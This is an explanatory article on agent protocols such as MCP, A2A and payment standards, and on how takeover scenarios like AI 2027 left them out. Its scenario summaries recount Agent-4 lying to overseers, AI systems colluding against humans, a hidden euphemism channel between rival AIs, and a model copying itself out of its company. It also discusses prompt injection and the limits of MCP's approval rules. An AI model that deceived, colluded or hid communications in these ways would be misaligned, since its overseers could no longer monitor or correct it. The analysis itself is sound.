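# Agent Infrastructure Protocols That AI Takeover Scenarios Did Not Foresee

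## What are agents, protocols and takeover scenarios?

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions and see their results. Since late 2024, AI companies, retailers and payment firms have published open standards for connecting agents to outside software, to one another and to shops. Over roughly the same period, forecasters have written scenarios, with dates, for how AI systems could take control from humans. In the best known, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the most important agents work inside a single company and the new standards play little or no part.

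### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can draft an email but cannot send it. To let the model act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, each with a name, a purpose and the inputs it needs. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request for a program to do something, such as search a calendar or send an email. The AI company Anthropic explains in *How tool use works* that the model never runs anything itself. A program outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code behind the tool.

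OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), uses preparing for a client meeting as an example. The user types a request, and the assistant's program sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns a call to the calendar tool with tomorrow's date. The program runs the search, finds a meeting at ten o'clock, and sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added at the end. The model then returns a second call, for recent news about the client, and perhaps a third, for earlier emails. This loop continues until the model returns ordinary text, the briefing, with no tool call in it.

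Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the program adds each result to the text it sends back to the model. Codex has to replace this history with a shorter version before the text reaches the maximum length the model can process.

For years, the word "agent" had no widely agreed definition. The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of it from the public. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Business managers often use the word differently, to mean a replacement for a member of staff. Willison's definition doesn't specify how capable or independent an agent is, so it covers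 both a meeting assistant and a system that runs research experiments for days.

The loop matters for safety in two ways. A program carries out every action, so it can refuse an action, record it or wait for the user's approval. But each result also becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step, and in the meeting example some of that text comes from web pages and emails that strangers wrote.

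### Three routes to other software

The calendar, the news site and the mailbox all run on other companies' software. An agent can reach them by operating the screen, by running code, or by calling tools through a protocol. All three methods technically involve tool calls, since Anthropic's list of tools includes one for running commands and one for controlling a desktop. The methods differ in whether the call goes to a desktop, a command line or a tool offered through a protocol.

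An agent that operates the screen works much as a person does. The program sends the model a picture of the screen, the model returns an instruction to click or type, and the program sends a new picture. This works with almost any application, and the application's owner does not have to cooperate or even know. The drawback is that the agent has to navigate menus and layouts designed for people, one step at a time.

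An agent that runs code writes a command or short program for a computer to execute. To find tomorrow's meetings, it might write a script that queries the calendar's application programming interface (API), which the calendar's maker provides so that other programs can access it. This is fast and flexible, but the agent needs the right documentation and credentials, each service has its own API, and some applications have none. *CLI-Anything* (2026) proposes a method for giving such graphical applications a command-line version, arguing that screen control makes agents imitate a human operator.

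A protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange, so that neither needs custom code for the other. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, the calendar's maker or a third party has to run a program called an MCP server. The server supplies a list of tools in a standard form, and any assistant that supports MCP can offer those tools to its model. In Bolin's account of Codex, a weather forecast tool from an MCP server appears in the same list as the built-in tool for running commands.

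Products now combine the routes. In Cowork, a product in which Claude, Anthropic's model, works with a user's files and applications, the agent first looks for a connector, typically a link to an MCP server. If there is none, it tries a browser, then the rest of the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives speed and reliability as the reasons for this order. In its example, fetching messages through a connection to Slack, a workplace chat service, takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. This is a vendor's description, not a measurement, but it fits how the two routes work. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defends agents that share the screen with their users, because people can follow and interrupt an agent more easily on an interface they understand.

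An agent without MCP could still read a calendar through a browser or a script. Any claim about what the protocols changed, for better or worse, should therefore count only the difference they make compared with these alternatives.

### Why a shared standard spreads

Suppose fifty companies make assistants and fifty shops want to sell through them. If every assistant needs its own connection to every shop, developers have to build 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections. If they all adopt one standard, each company and shop implements it once, which takes 50 + 50 = 100 implementations. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026) call this problem an "N x N integration bottleneck" and offer the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) as the remedy. UCP is a standard from Google, Shopify and several retailers that covers purchases from product search to order tracking.

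A standard saves more work as the number of assistants and shops grows. Linking *n* assistants to *m* shops takes *n* × *m* connections without a standard and *n* + *m* implementations with one. With two of each, both totals are four, so the standard saves nothing. With three of each, six implementations replace nine connections, and with fifty of each, 100 replace 2,500. To reach all fifty assistants, a fifty-first shop would have to arrange fifty connections without the standard, but build only one implementation with it. That implementation becomes more useful with each assistant that joins, so early adopters make the standard more attractive to later ones.

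The earlier protocols were developed for the same reason. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard that lets separately built agents discover one another and delegate tasks, addressed a similar problem. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains had been writing custom code for each pair of agents. If any agent may need to work with any other, a hundred agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

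The arithmetic overstates the work a standard saves, because nobody would have built all 2,500 connections. Large shops would have connected to popular assistants, but most other pairs would have remained unconnected. A standard's larger effect is therefore to create connections that would not otherwise exist. Even with a common message format, a shop still has to decide which assistants to admit and whom to hold responsible when an order goes wrong.

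There is also more than one standard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), a glossary from a payments trade publication, advises merchants not to wait for a single winner because there probably won't be one. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* compares seven protocols as of October 2026 and predicts that some will merge or fade. Having several standards only partly weakens the argument from arithmetic. If three standards competed for the same job and all hundred companies implemented all three, the total would be 300, still far below 2,500. Several of the protocols also do different jobs and work together. For example, a shop that uses UCP can exchange its messages over MCP, A2A or an ordinary API.

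### Takeover scenarios and the monolithic lab agent

A takeover scenario is a story about how AI systems could displace human control. Its writers give specific months, numbers and technical steps, partly so that readers can later compare the story with events. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses coding agents to speed up its AI research until, by the end of 2027, its systems surpass people at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the race between companies and countries continues and humans lose control. In the other, a slowdown keeps humans in charge, with power held by a small committee of company leaders and officials.

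Kokotajlo and the other writers presented this scenario as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely year for such events, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed, and named similar earlier scenarios by L Rudolf L and Josh C. Any such scenario has to leave out most of the world, so an omission counts against it only if the missing element would have changed the course of events.

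The typical agent in these scenarios is a monolithic lab agent, meaning one company's model running in many copies on that company's own computers. For example, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in the spring of 2027, and 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, by September. When OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 did this", they mean the whole collective.

The assistant that prepares for a meeting, by contrast, may use one company's model, a second company's calendar tool and a third's news service, and it may hand the booking of a room to an agent that a fourth company runs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out that most safety methods assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be a single system able to do any task that people routinely do. Its builder could test it, characterise its behaviour and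 add safeguards. They want researchers to take seriously a "patchwork" alternative, in which general ability first appears across a network of more limited agents that pass work to one another. They call protocols such as MCP and A2A a critical enabler of this alternative.

Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis is about a future network, and it rests more on economic reasoning and analogies with firms and markets than on observation of such a network. The distinction between the two kinds of agent is not perfectly sharp. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of one underlying model, and OpenBrain releases some of its models to the public. But there is still a definite difference, which is whether one organisation controls the model, the computers and the tools all at once.

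### The protocols and *AI 2027* in order of date

MCP had been public for a little over four months when the scenario *AI 2027* appeared. Google announced A2A that same month, and the standards for shopping and payment followed from September. The standards have kept changing since their release. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) introduced a new version of MCP on the protocol's first anniversary, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July 2026 version as the fifth. Control of the two oldest protocols has passed from the companies that launched them to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

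| Date | Event | What the release covers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP | Connecting AI applications to outside tools and data |
| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears | A takeover scenario that centres on one company's agents |
| April 2025 | Google announces A2A | Discovery and delegation between separately built agents |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A | The same ground as A2A |
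| September 2025 | Google announces the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a user authorised an agent's payment |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and the payment company Stripe publish the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Checkout through an AI assistant |
| 25 November 2025 | Model Context Protocol releases a new specification | Revision of MCP |
| December 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation | Governance of MCP |
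| 11 January 2026 | Google, Shopify and retailers launch UCP | The whole purchase, from search to order tracking |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0 | First stable specification, with signed descriptions of agents |
| 28 July 2026 | Fifth MCP specification | Simpler operation at large scale and stricter authorisation |
| August 2026 | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation | Governance of A2A |
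| By October 2026 | The Personal Agent Protocol and PACT, a rival from the company Decagon, are public | Whether a customer has allowed an agent to act on an account |

### Capability and exposure

How the protocols bear on takeover scenarios depends on whether they made agents more capable than the scenarios assumed, and whether they left agents more exposed. An agent is more exposed when outsiders or its own errors can cause harm through its access in more ways, or in more serious ones.

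Both can rise together, because the same connection can add to each. An early example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 with a browser, a command line and links to services such as Gmail. It scored 35.3% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, and 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet files directly. In the announcement reporting these scores, OpenAI also warned that the agent's wider range of tools and larger number of users raised its overall risk. It emphasized prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that a model wrongly treats as instructions. Such text on a web page could lead the agent to pass on private data from a connected account.

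Protection does not automatically extend to each new connection, either. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks they can access. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A user who adds a calendar server to such an agent gets a better briefing before the meeting, but then depends on the precautions of whoever runs the server.

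## What did the scenarios say about how agents would be connected?

*AI 2027* does not mention MCP, although the standard was already public. It also mentions no other standard for connecting tools, communicating between agents or making payments, even in its footnotes and 23 appendices. The word "protocol" appears only in passages about encryption on Nvidia's chips and about monitoring a treaty between the United States and China.

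Yet the agents in the story order food, take instructions from colleagues, share work among copies of themselves and bargain with foreign rivals. Kokotajlo and the other writers had to give them some way of doing each of these things, and those choices show how they expected agents to be connected more clearly than the missing names do.

### Software made for people

The first agents in the story, in mid-2025, are personal assistants that operate a computer. Advertisements suggest asking them to order a burrito through the delivery service DoorDash or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. They check with the user when necessary, for example before a purchase. This is the screen-operating route. The writers used OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, to state how good they expected agents to be at it.

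A footnote to this passage is the closest thing in the scenario to a forecast about payments. In it, most people are at first reluctant to let an assistant buy anything without oversight, but over the next few years automatic approval of small purchases becomes normal as the assistants grow more reliable and earn trust. The footnote covers only the relationship between a user and an assistant. A shop that receives an order from an agent also needs to know whether the user authorized it, a problem that payment standards began to address in September 2025.

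Coding agents in the story behave more like employees and take instructions through Slack and Microsoft Teams. In another footnote, OpenBrain develops a curriculum to train its model to use Slack, so that the model will fit better into company routines. This is the reverse of MCP, because OpenBrain adapts the model to the software instead of giving the software a standard connection.

Training makes sense within the story. By March 2027 AI has fully automated coding at OpenBrain, and the company can quickly produce new environments to teach its models skills they lack. Teaching a model to use one more application should then take little work. If real companies reached that point, a shared standard would save them much less work than it does today.

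Businesses in the story have trouble putting agents to use. By July 2027 there has never been a better time to be a consultant on integrating AI, and in late 2026 slow procurement holds up the Department of Defense. These are problems of organisation and skill, and nobody in the story solves them with a common message format. One footnote mentions Glean, a workplace search product, as an example of business tools that will offer increasingly autonomous agents.

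Even the superhuman systems of 2028 mostly use channels that people already have. They direct factory workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, stay on the phone with suppliers to track parts, and advise American diplomats through earpieces. The writers seem to have assumed that a capable enough agent can use whatever a person can use, which would make special connections for agents a convenience that a scenario about superintelligence could leave out.

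### Agents in contact with other agents

Agents in the story interact a great deal, nearly always inside OpenBrain. Each superhuman coder built on Agent-3 amounts to about eight copies of the model. According to a footnote, these may be smaller or specialised models to which Agent-3 delegates parts of a task. OpenBrain also trains Agent-3 in groups. In a typical exercise, a thousand copies are given a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and have to make progress on the problems together.

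In AI 2027, the models learn to work together slowly. According to an appendix, large organizations of Agent-2 copies are probably not very effective. By November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as a near-perfect "hive mind". A2A is also meant for delegation, but it serves agents that may need to discover one another, agree on a message format and decide whether to trust a stranger. Copies of one model on one company's computers don't have to do any of this.

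In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee, made up of company leaders and officials, locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies of Agent-4 lose their direct link and have to write to one another in English, in Slack. Weaker models are fast enough to read all these messages, and the safety team uses them to find lies Agent-4 has told. The team then isolates older versions of Agent-4 and questions them separately about their research. They can't agree on a story and contradict one another, which helps produce the evidence that persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down.

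The scenarios therefore covered how agents communicate and whether people can read their messages, but in the setting of a single company's private channel. The same question arises when agents from different companies exchange messages, but then no single safety team has access to all of them.

Only the most advanced agents from rival organisations communicate with each other. In the ending where the race continues, the Chinese system DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against humans. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, OpenBrain's later and better-aligned system. A footnote suggests it might do this by placing euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 can interpret and people cannot. Because neither system trusts the other, they agree to design a joint successor whose overriding purpose is to enforce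 their treaty, and chips that can run only that successor.

This is agent-to-agent contact across organisations, with a means of enforcement, and the scenario included it before Google announced A2A. But it has little in common with a travel agent's software booking a room through a hotel's software. The scenario includes nothing like the thousands of ordinary companies whose agents might deal with one another every day.

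### Fewer outside links as the agents improve

OpenBrain's best agents become less connected to the outside world as they become more capable. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain then shuts most of its data centres' external connections but keeps the fast links between sites that train models together. In August the White House orders it to restrict its internet connections further. By then China has cut the outside links of its own main site.

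Dean (2025) writes in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that protecting weights from criminal gangs and insiders depends mainly on restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres, because a thief has to move about two terabytes. Research secrets are far harder to contain, because a kilobyte of text could hold a useful part of a month's best ideas. Dean names messaging platforms such as Slack as one place where attackers might steal such text.

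Tool calls and their results are usually short text as well. A company could slow its connections enough to make stealing a model impractical and still let its agents exchange messages with outside services. OpenBrain's precautions against weight theft are therefore compatible with protocols, though its precautions against leaks of secrets are harder to reconcile with them.

OpenBrain does release a weaker model, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027, and new apps and business software flood the market. Presumably many of those products would have to connect to one another. The story covers only their existence and their effect on jobs and public opinion before returning to events inside OpenBrain and the two governments.

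### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

The scenario left out MCP, which already existed, so "did not foresee" is the wrong description for it. Google announced A2A six days after the scenario appeared, and the shopping and payment standards came later still, so it is accurate to say that the scenario did not forecast any of these.

Nothing in *AI 2027* implies that companies would not agree on shared standards, so leaving them out was an omission rather than a forecast that events contradicted. Its passages on assistants predict agents that operate screens, and such agents did appear. ChatGPT agent had direct links to some services as well as a browser, so the scenario described one of the agent's routes to other software and missed another.

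The five supplements to AI 2027 partly reflect what its writers focused on. They cover computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander credits them with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. None is devoted to how businesses would deploy agents or link them together.

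Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, meaning a system that can do all the coding of its best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from a model that does very well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and listed what it would still lack. It would need to handle month-long projects, large codebases and several projects at once, work without ready-made feedback, and gain specialist skills. It would also need to become cheaper and faster. They added an allowance for gaps they had not thought of.

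The named gaps do not include access to outside tools. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a coder that works on its employer's code, where the company can grant whatever access it likes, so skill is a more plausible bottleneck than connection. The omission would make less sense for an assistant that has to deal with a bank, an airline and a landlord.

### How the writers graded their own forecast

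On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by Lifland and Kokotajlo. They converted each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They averaged these within categories and combined the results, which gave an overall pace of 58% to 66% of the scenario's, depending on the method. Their headline figure is roughly 65%.

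Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these figures less informative because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would dominate the result. The headline figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about which measures best track AI progress.

They used the pace to shift the scenario's later dates. The story's decisive year begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the speed, those 21 months become about 32 and end in late 2027. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

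They quoted and commented on the rest of the story passage by passage. They judged the passage about personal assistants correct, citing an animation in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent that shows the agent booking a trip on Expedia. They also agreed that such agents had struggled to find many users. They called the passage about coding agents fairly accurate, citing Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025. They thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected.

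Only one of these verdicts concerns how agents were connected. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that people had used coding agents especially often through Slack or Teams, but they considered the spirit of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently. Their post does not assess tool standards, contact between companies' agents, or the footnote about automatic purchases.

Their procedure could hardly have produced one, because it compares what the scenario contains with what happened, and a development missing from the scenario cannot lower the score. The 65% measures only how fast the developments the writers described came about, so it is no evidence about whether they left out something important.

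A later assessment by the same team, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was more favourable. It estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as a working figure. The team was pleased with the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", but considered the mid-2026 section more of a miss, largely because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one.

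That update does discuss agents in relation to security. In the scenario, OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026. The team wrote that it was unclear how current AI agents fit into this scale, but that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against them. The scale, which Dean took from the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers by budget, time and staff. It has no obvious place for an agent that a company has itself connected to its systems.

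### Other scenarios

Like *AI 2027*, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, published in February 2025, concentrates on one company's model. It begins with a fictional company, OpenEye, releasing a model that can operate users' computers. The danger comes from a more advanced successor that gains control inside the company and spreads copies of itself to computers elsewhere. The story has agents in many places, but they are copies of the same model with the same aims.

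Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It includes AI "bureaucracies", in which several models, or one model with several sets of instructions, pass parts of a job to one another. This anticipates the way many agents now delegate work. Like *AI 2027*, though, the scenario focuses on what such a bureaucracy can do and doesn't describe shared rules for connecting one firm's bureaucracy to another's.

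The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead wrote several contrasting scenarios, including decentralised futures. But a scenario can describe who owns AI without specifying how the systems exchange messages. Ten companies could each own a powerful model without connecting it to the others, and one company's model could use tools from thousands of suppliers.

More recently, the AI Futures Project has itself published work on several powerful AIs at once. In January 2026 its blog carried a post by Steven Veld entitled *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

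### Writers who expected many connected systems

Other researchers had been thinking about networks of AI systems for years. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that developers could build advanced AI as a growing range of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Each service would perform a bounded task, and some would develop further services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. On this view, the whole collection is what matters, and its abilities depend on how well people and software can combine the services.

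Drexler thought this structure could make advanced AI easier to control, since each service has a limited job. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) described how a similar structure could go wrong. In its central story, companies automate their management and then trade more and more with other automated companies. Each system does what its company wants, but together they form a "production web" that people can no longer understand or stop, and that eventually uses up resources humans need to survive.

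In Critch's story, competition drives the process, and if one company withdraws, another takes its place. No model has to plot against its makers. The story depends on machines at different companies dealing with one another faster than people can follow, so connections between agents matter much more than in *AI 2027*. Critch did not need to specify the message formats, but A2A and the payment standards would work.

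Two papers from early 2025 came closer to describing the protocols themselves. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues called for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents to govern how agents interact with the world. They proposed ways to tie an agent to a responsible person or company, certify its properties, give agents separate channels for their traffic, and undo harmful actions. A2A and the payment standards later took on several of these functions, at least in part. The paper appeared in January 2025, before both *AI 2027* and the announcement of A2A.

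Chan and colleagues were recommending what people should build, not predicting what companies would build. They focused mainly on accountability and safety, whereas the companies' announcements put more emphasis on saving developers work. A reader of the paper would have been well prepared for agent protocols to exist, but could not have learned from it which functions would arrive first or how well they would work.

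The following month, Lewis Hammond and a large group of colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The paper divided the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination (agents with compatible aims still get in each other's way), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate against the interests of people). It also examined conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects and security weaknesses that testing each agent alone would not reveal, because they arise only when agents interact.

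The idea of many connected agents was available when Kokotajlo and his coauthors finished *AI 2027*, but mostly in work that gave no timeline. Drexler, Chan and Hammond described structures and risks, and Critch told a story whose force does not depend on particular dates. *AI 2027* and Clymer gave dates and a sequence of events, which are much easier to follow with one company and one model.

### What a scenario can leave out

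*AI 2027* acknowledges some of its omissions. For instance, it says OpenBrain would be expected to release models more often than the story shows, but it leaves some releases out for brevity. A tool standard could have been left out for the same reason, since readers who know that an agent can order a burrito through a website do not need to know that it could also use a protocol.

Brevity alone is a weak explanation for leaving out MCP, because the writers found room for other small details. They specify the type of contract that the Department of Defense uses to hire OpenBrain, though they admit in a footnote that they are not at all confident of it and chose something specific for concreteness. In an appendix, they defend concreteness as the point of the exercise, since it forced them to work through steps that abstract discussions skip.

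A better defence is that the standards would not have changed the ending. The decisive events in the story take place among copies of OpenBrain's model on OpenBrain's computers, where the company can set up any link it wants without asking anyone. When a link affects the outcome, as the shared memory bank does, the writers describe it. This defence is sound as long as the decisive agents stay inside one company, an assumption that Critch's production web and the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues call into question.

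## How does the Model Context Protocol work, and how widely is it used?

Agents outside a single AI company matter more when they can easily reach other companies' software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them a common way to find out which tools a service offers and to call those tools. It was partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which made it easier to add support for programming languages across many development tools.

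### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as ChatGPT or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so the host runs a separate client for each server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, creates one client when it connects to a server from Sentry, which tracks software errors, and a second when it connects to a server for local files.

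"Server" refers to a role, not a machine. The file server in this example runs on the same computer as the editor and typically serves only that editor, while Sentry's server runs on Sentry's own platform and typically serves many clients.

The host keeps the conversation history. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see the whole conversation or other servers. A calendar server might learn that someone wants tomorrow's meetings, but not why. The host handles every call and result, so the application's maker could keep a full record of the calls, but that record would not show what another company's server does with a request.

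### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that take an action or fetch information. Resources are data, such as the contents of a file, that the application can read and pass to the model. Prompts are templates for a request, which a user might pick from a menu. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that the model controls tools, the application controls resources and the user controls prompts.

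Model Context Protocol illustrates prompts, resources and tools with the example of planning a holiday. A user picks a vacation-planning prompt and enters the route, New York to Barcelona, along with the dates and a budget of $3,000. The user also selects resources, including a calendar and the record of an earlier trip to Spain, and the application gives them to the model. The model then calls tools on three servers to search for flights and hotels, check the weather, book the trip, add it to the calendar and send an email.

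In this example the model acts only through tools, so they matter most for what an agent can achieve or damage. The example also shows that the separation between servers has limits. The two servers never exchange messages, but a prompt from the travel company's server leads the model to call a tool on the weather server.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The application needs to know which tools are available, so it requests a list from each server. The sample list in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has one tool, "get_weather", which needs a city name or zip code. The server also sends how long the list stays fresh, in this case five minutes.

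The application combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model. The model compares the user's question with the descriptions, picks the weather tool and fills in the city. The application takes the model's tool call, finds the server that offers the tool and sends it a short message with these parts:

| Part of the message | What it means |
|---|---|
| `"jsonrpc": "2.0"` | The message format, a general standard for asking another program to run a function |
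| `"id": 2` | A number that lets the application match the reply to the request |
| `"method": "tools/call"` | The type of request, which would be "tools/list" if the application were asking for the list |
| `"name": "get_weather"` | The tool, exactly as it appeared in the list |
| `"location": "New York"` | The input the model chose |

A real request also carries some metadata, which the specification leaves out of this example for brevity.

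The server's reply has the same id as the request and contains a short text, "72°F and partly cloudy." The application adds this text to the conversation, where the model can use it for its next step.

Failed calls work the same way. If the model tries to book a flight for a date in the past, the server returns an explanation of the mistake as the result. The application should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the date and try again without involving the user.

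### Who decides at each step

| Step | Who decides | What the specification asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a server | The user or the application's maker | The application controls which connections to allow |
| Listing tools | The server's operator | The server must answer, but may show fewer tools to a user with fewer permissions |
| Choosing a tool and its inputs | The model | No rule on how the model chooses |
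| Approving the call | The user, if the application asks | The application should let a person refuse, and should show the inputs first |
| Carrying out the call | The server's operator | The server must check the inputs and control access |
| Using the result | The application, then the model | The application should check the result before the model receives it |
| Answering a server's question | The user | The application must show which server is asking and offer a way to decline |

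In the Model Context Protocol, human approval of tool calls is a SHOULD, which in technical standards means a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. An absolute requirement would be marked MUST.

The specification's overview says applications must obtain explicit consent before using any tool. This appears stricter, but the "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such keywords their formal meaning only when they are in capitals. The overview also says that MCP itself cannot enforce these principles. A server cannot reliably determine whether a person approved a message it receives.

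An application can therefore approve some calls automatically without breaking a binding rule, and the project's documentation suggests settings that approve certain safe operations in advance. Under MCP, the application's maker and the user decide which calls need approval. The footnote in *AI 2027* about automatic approval of small purchases concerned the same decision. MCP also doesn't specify how the application uses its model or what it keeps in the conversation.

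### What changed in July 2026

The first version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) described MCP as a "stateful session protocol". Before an application could call a tool, it had to exchange opening messages with the server about versions and features. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the application had to include in every later request. This design worked well for a server on one developer's computer.

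A large online service, however, runs on many machines, and a program called a load balancer distributes requests among them. Google explained to developers that a session ID tied the application to the one machine that held the session in its memory. Operators had to either make the load balancer send each user back to the same machine or build a store of sessions that all the machines could read. McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer who helps maintain MCP, notes in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that this complicated large deployments even when the tools didn't need to keep any information between requests.

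By December 2025 some companies were handling millions of MCP requests a day, and *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (Van Gent and Smith, 2025) described the protocol's connections as a bottleneck. Van Gent and Smith lead the group that works on how MCP messages travel. At Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models where Smith works, a single tool call could generate over 100 protocol messages. *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by the two, also describes a safety problem. If a server's developer misunderstood what a session covered, two conversations could share the same session, and instructions from the first could influence the second.

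The version of 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange and the sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and a list of the features the application supports, so any of the service's machines can answer it. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), remote requests must also carry their type and, for a tool call, the tool's name in a header. A company can then direct, count or block calls to a particular tool without reading the rest of the message.

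Some services still have to remember things between calls, such as what is in a customer's shopping cart. Under the new version, a tool creates the cart and returns an identifier, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The maintainers prefer this to hidden sessions because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The drawback, according to Kearns (2026) in *MCP in production*, is that the server's operator now has to decide who owns each cart, how long it lasts and when to delete it, since no session ends and clears it away.

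The revision also fixed the feature that lets servers ask users questions during a task. MCP had included this feature since at least its June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but the user's answer could reach a different machine from the one that sent the question. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, major providers had not released the feature because of this unreliability.

Suppose a model calls a tool to clean up a folder. Before it returns a result, the server sends back a question, "Delete 3 files?", and a record of the unfinished job. The application shows the user the question, then sends the original call again with the answer and the record attached. Any machine can finish the job, because the message contains everything it needs. The user can accept, decline or close the question. A server may send a question only while handling a request from the application, so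 each question traces back to something the user or the agent started.

The database company Supabase plans to use elicitation, in which a server requests input from the user, to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. For passwords and payment details, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the server to send the user to a web page, so that the information never passes through the application or the model.

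A question from the server can be more informative than the application's own approval screen, since the server's operator knows what the action will do. But it protects the user only if the operator decides to ask. The protection also depends on the application, because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) allows the application to gather the requested information "from the user or other sources", so the operator cannot be certain that a "yes" came from a person.

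The revision broke existing software that relied on sessions, so developers had to rewrite the affected parts. In return, the maintainers promised to announce the retirement of any feature at least twelve months before removing it. They have begun this process for three features, including one that let a server request text from the application's model. For long jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets a server immediately return a reference number, which the application uses to check progress later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* that Tasks became generally available in Claude that November.

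### From Anthropic's project to a shared foundation

Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the timeline in MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP*, the launch partners included the payments company Block and the coding platform Replit. Several coding tools, including Cursor and Windsurf, added support during 2025, and late that year OpenAI brought MCP to apps in ChatGPT. By 9 December, the products that supported MCP included ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Model Context Protocol (2025).

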